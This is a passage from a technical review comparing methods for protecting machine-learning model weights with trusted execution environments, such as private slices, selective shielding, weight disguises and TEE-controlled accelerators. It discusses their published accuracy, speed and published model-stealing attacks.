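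The table gives test accuracies in percent. The MirrorNet rows are for a thin copy with four channels, and the GNNVault rows are for a rectifier that runs layer by layer beside the exposed network.

| Design and task | Original model | Exposed part alone | With private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorNet, VGG-7 on CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 73.3 | 91.9 |
| MirrorNet, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
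| TBNet, VGG18 on CIFAR-100 | 67.41 | 42.64 | 68.37 |
| TBNet, ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 | 71.03 | 20.29 | 69.49 |
| GNNVault, research papers (Cora) | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 |
| GNNVault, computer products | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 |

In all three designs, data flow only into the TEE until it returns the final label. No private features reach the GPU, so these designs don't need the masks and pads that TEESlice uses. eNNclave has the same advantage. However, the TEE has to do all the remaining processing of those features itself. In TEESlice, an early slice can send its correction back to the GPU, which then runs the rest of the backbone on it.

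One-way flow keeps private features inside the TEE, but it does not protect private information in the exposed weights. The exposed half of the MirrorNet VGG-16 classifies 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any queries by the attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, attackers facing a fully shielded model averaged 16.4% after nearly 500 queries. The networks differ, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. When the thin copy has only one channel, the exposed VGG-16 reaches 94.3% alone, so a thief who took it would lose almost no accuracy.

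The MirrorNet evaluation measures only how well the exposed network works as it stands. MirrorNet's designers argue that an attacker would have to retrain that network from scratch. But they also showed that an attacker with 1% of the data could restore a small network missing its last layer, and they did not try a similar attack on their own exposed networks.

In the TBNet evaluation, an attacker who retrained the exposed VGG18 branch on all the CIFAR-100 training images reached 65.59% accuracy, compared with 68.37% for the complete system. Liu and colleagues treat the remaining gap as evidence of protection, but someone who already has all the training data has little reason to steal the model. A better test would compare an attacker who has a few hundred labeled images and the exposed branch with one who has the same images and only a public network.

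Another TBNet experiment raises doubts about whether the exposed branch is worth having. When it was removed and the shielded branch was retrained alone, the VGG18 still reached 87.57% on CIFAR-10, about three points below the full TBNet. A firm that could accept that loss could keep the entire model in the TEE and expose nothing. It would give up little speed, because TBNet ran at most 1.22 times faster than the original model did inside the TEE. The shielded branch alone might be faster than TBNet, because it would not have to wait for the exposed branch.

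GNNVault comes closest to the private-slice principle because the real links never influence the exposed network. Ding and colleagues tested this with an attack that used the similarity of items' features to infer which items were linked. They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a linked pair above an unlinked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Cora, the best version of the attack scored 0.972 against an unprotected network and 0.765 against GNNVault. It scored 0.754 against a network that had never used any links, so most of the attack's remaining success against GNNVault came from the public features.

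But the exposed network learns from the labels of the private task. That is harmless if the labels are public, since anyone could train the same network. If the labels are private, as a hospital's diagnoses are, training on them would break the rule that private data must not change exposed weights. GNNVault also assumes that attackers only observe. One-way flow does not prevent an active attacker, who could feed altered features into the TEE and watch how the output label changes.

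### How the main alternatives compare

A developer can also protect a finished model without training a separate private part. *TensorShield* shields only the weights that would help an attacker most. *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) and *Amulet* (Mao and colleagues) disguise the weights that go to the GPU. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues) run the whole model in a TEE that can use the device's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for neural-network arithmetic.

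| System | What it keeps secret | Protects a private base network? | New training? | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | Private slices | No | Yes | 4.4 to 6.2 times slower than an unprotected ResNet18 on a GPU |
| TensorShield | Selected weights | No | No | 4.32 times faster than the whole model in a TEE, on average |
| GroupCover | All weights, by disguise | If the disguise holds | No | 19% overhead over no protection |
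| Amulet | All weights, by disguise | If the disguise holds | No | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected time |
| SLIM | All weights, by disguise | If the disguise holds | No | Up to 13.8 times faster than earlier disguises |
| TZ-LLM | Whole model | Yes | No | 5.2% to 28.3% longer to the first token, then 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| ASGARD | Whole model | Yes | No | Almost the same as no protection |

The speeds were measured on different machines against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Hardware can change the results a lot. GroupCover reports 19% overhead, but on a phone board with small images, it took three times as long as running the whole network in the TEE.

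### Shielding only the weights that matter

TensorShield looks for the layers where *D* would not help an attacker, so that it can leave them exposed. Sun and colleagues score each tensor, which here means one block of weights within the network:

criticality = importance × (1 − similarity)

Importance measures how much the latest changes to the tensor's weights reduced the training loss, averaged over those weights. Similarity compares heat maps from the finished model and the public one, which show the parts of a picture that influence each model's decision. If the maps match, the attacker already has that ability from the public download, and the score is close to zero. The developer shields the highest-scoring tensors and runs a shortened trial attack to check whether stealing the model is about as hard as it would be with the whole model in the TEE.

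On average, attackers' copies of models protected by TensorShield were only 1.03 times as accurate as their copies of fully shielded models. TEESlice's ratio was 1.32, but the two experiments used different models and training settings. TensorShield's headline speed-up of 5.85 times is relative to GroupCover, not to running the whole model in the TEE. Part of the gain depends on a usable GPU. On a Raspberry Pi without one, TensorShield was 2.11 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE.

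This makes TensorShield attractive to a developer who has a finished image network and can't accept a loss of accuracy. But it still leaves private weights exposed and relies on trial attacks to justify this. It also assumes that the attacker can download the base model, so it protects a secret base network no better than TEESlice does.

TensorShield may have a more serious gap in how it handles features. To save time, it masks only the features that would reveal membership. With the smallest images, it ran the critical tensors inside the TEE and masked nothing. An attacker who recorded the unmasked features going into and out of such a tensor might be able to solve for its weights, just as an observer could with an unmasked private slice. The stealing tests used exposed weights and a limited number of queries, so they would not have detected this.

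### Disguising the weights

Disguises appeal to a developer who wants to send all the heavy layers to the GPU without retraining the model. But the TEE has to undo the disguise with little computation, and disguises that allow this tend to have a simple structure.

ArrowCloak, published in 2025, shows how this can go wrong. It treats a weight matrix as a set of vectors and replaces each vector *w* with

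*pw* + *qv*

The numbers *p* and *q* differ from vector to vector, but all the vectors in the matrix share the same secret *v*. ArrowCloak also shuffles the order of the vectors. The TEE can quickly remove the mask from the GPU's result because it has to multiply the input by *v* only once. But sharing *v* also makes every mask point along the same line. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described an attack that estimates this line from the disguised weights, removes it, and matches what remains with the public model.

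The attack needed no queries to the protected model and no training data. Across six combinations of model and task, it recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order. The rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers had based their security argument on Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. For that argument to work, they needed to show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak's disguise could also solve Learning with Errors. They only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble the problem, which does not show that undoing the disguise is hard.

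Using more than one shared mask direction weakens the attack but removes the reason for using the GPU. With 512 directions in a BERT language model, the rebuilt copy agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time. But to remove such a mask from the output of one of BERT's 768 × 768 matrices, the TEE would need 2 × 512 × 768 multiplications per token, about a third more than it would need to run the layer itself.

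The broader attack by Zhou and colleagues on ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO also defeated TransLinkGuard and NNSplitter. Across ten combinations of model and task, the attacker's substitute models averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% accuracy against each of the five schemes. The average was 91.1% when the attacker had the unprotected weights and 62.5% when the model was fully shielded.

Both attacks compare the disguised weights with a public version of the model. Attackers couldn't make that comparison if the laboratory had never released its base network. Disguises might therefore work best for the models that private slices can't protect, but this is a guess until someone tests disguises on a secret base network.

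Neither attack targeted GroupCover, Amulet or SLIM, which mix the weights more thoroughly. The GroupCover paper, co-written by TEESlice's lead author, found that an attacker could recover about 97% of a model protected by earlier disguises. GroupCover uses more randomness and makes groups of weights cover one another. Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices. The features stay disguised from layer to layer, so the GPU exchanges data with the TEE only twice per prediction, however deep the network is. SLIM also keeps features disguised across consecutive layers of a language model to avoid frequent exchanges.

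Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that Amulet's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. If the proof holds, a developer gets full protection without retraining, masking every layer or storing pads. After ArrowCloak, a careful developer would want outside cryptographers to check the proof before relying on it. A failure would also affect devices already sold, because an owner can copy the disguised weights today and keep them until someone finds an attack. With private slices, the owner can copy only the public backbone, which is already available to download.

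### Giving the TEE an accelerator

Recent work on phone chips lets the TEE use a fast processor, so the developer does not need to split the model.

TZ-LLM runs language models inside Arm's TrustZone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stored at 8 bits per weight takes up about 8 GB, too much for a phone to reserve permanently. Loading it into secure memory on demand delayed the model's start by 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt on the CPU then took 164 seconds.

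Wang and colleagues shorten the first delay by loading and decrypting later layers while earlier ones are running. They reduce the second by letting the TEE take over the NPU when needed. The phone's operating system still schedules the work, but a small driver inside the TEE, about 1,000 lines of code, starts each protected job. The NPU processed prompts 12.5 times faster than the processor but produced later tokens only 1.3 times faster. The unprotected system in their comparison used the same staged loading, so an app that kept its model permanently in memory would start sooner than either system.

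ASGARD puts the model in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. A small trusted program keeps the phone's main operating system out. Most of the remaining delay comes from NPU interrupts that force an exit from the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues rearranged one object-detection network to cut these exits from 13 to 2, and it ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version.

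Both prototypes ran on Rockchip processors, and neither needs new hardware or changes to the model's weights. Neither protects against physical attacks, and a private slice in a phone's TrustZone wouldn't either. The main obstacle for an app developer is that both systems change software beneath the apps, so the phone's manufacturer would have to install them.

On computers with separate graphics cards, the equivalent is a GPU with its own TEE. In 2024, Li and colleagues rejected this option for ordinary users because Nvidia's H100 was too expensive. Nvidia has since added confidential computing to its Blackwell generation, but in August 2026 *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* still described mature support as largely limited to recent server hardware. The objection therefore still holds for a customer's laptop, but it is weaker for a hospital group that can buy one secure server for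 many clinics and is willing to send the scans there.

### Where private slices still make sense

The TZ-LLM paper criticises TEESlice for requiring changes to the model and for leaving part of it outside the TEE. Changing the model is a real drawback, because the developer has to retrain it and may lose accuracy. Leaving weights outside the TEE is a problem only when they are secret. This doesn't affect the hospital, because anyone can already download the weights it leaves outside, but it rules out TEESlice for the laboratory, whose weights are secret.

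Methods that disguise a model's private weights have repeatedly failed, which strengthens the case for a private slice on a public backbone. None of the 2026 attacks on disguised weights applies to this design, because the GPU holds no private weights. The developer can confirm this by comparing the weights on the GPU with the public file.

Sharing a backbone also helps a developer who has many tasks, which was NetTailor's original purpose. A hospital could use one public network for chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, and keep only a small set of slices for each. This could save storage even where the speed gain is modest.

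Progress on phones has weakened the case for private slices. A developer usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation to run its own code in TrustZone, whether that code is a slice or a whole model. If the manufacturer also gives the TEE access to the NPU, the developer can protect the complete original model with little delay and without a public backbone, retraining or a supply of pads. A phone maker shipping its own language model therefore has little reason to choose private slices.

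Many laptops have a fast GPU outside any TEE, which is the arrangement that private slices were designed for, but Intel's newer consumer processors no longer have the SGX enclave that held the slices in the TEESlice prototype. A clinic's own server with a modern processor TEE and an ordinary graphics card may be the better fit today. The clinic could use it to classify large scans in bursts, without buying a confidential GPU or sending patients' images elsewhere. It should first measure how fast the whole model runs inside the same TEE, since newer server processors may already be fast enough.
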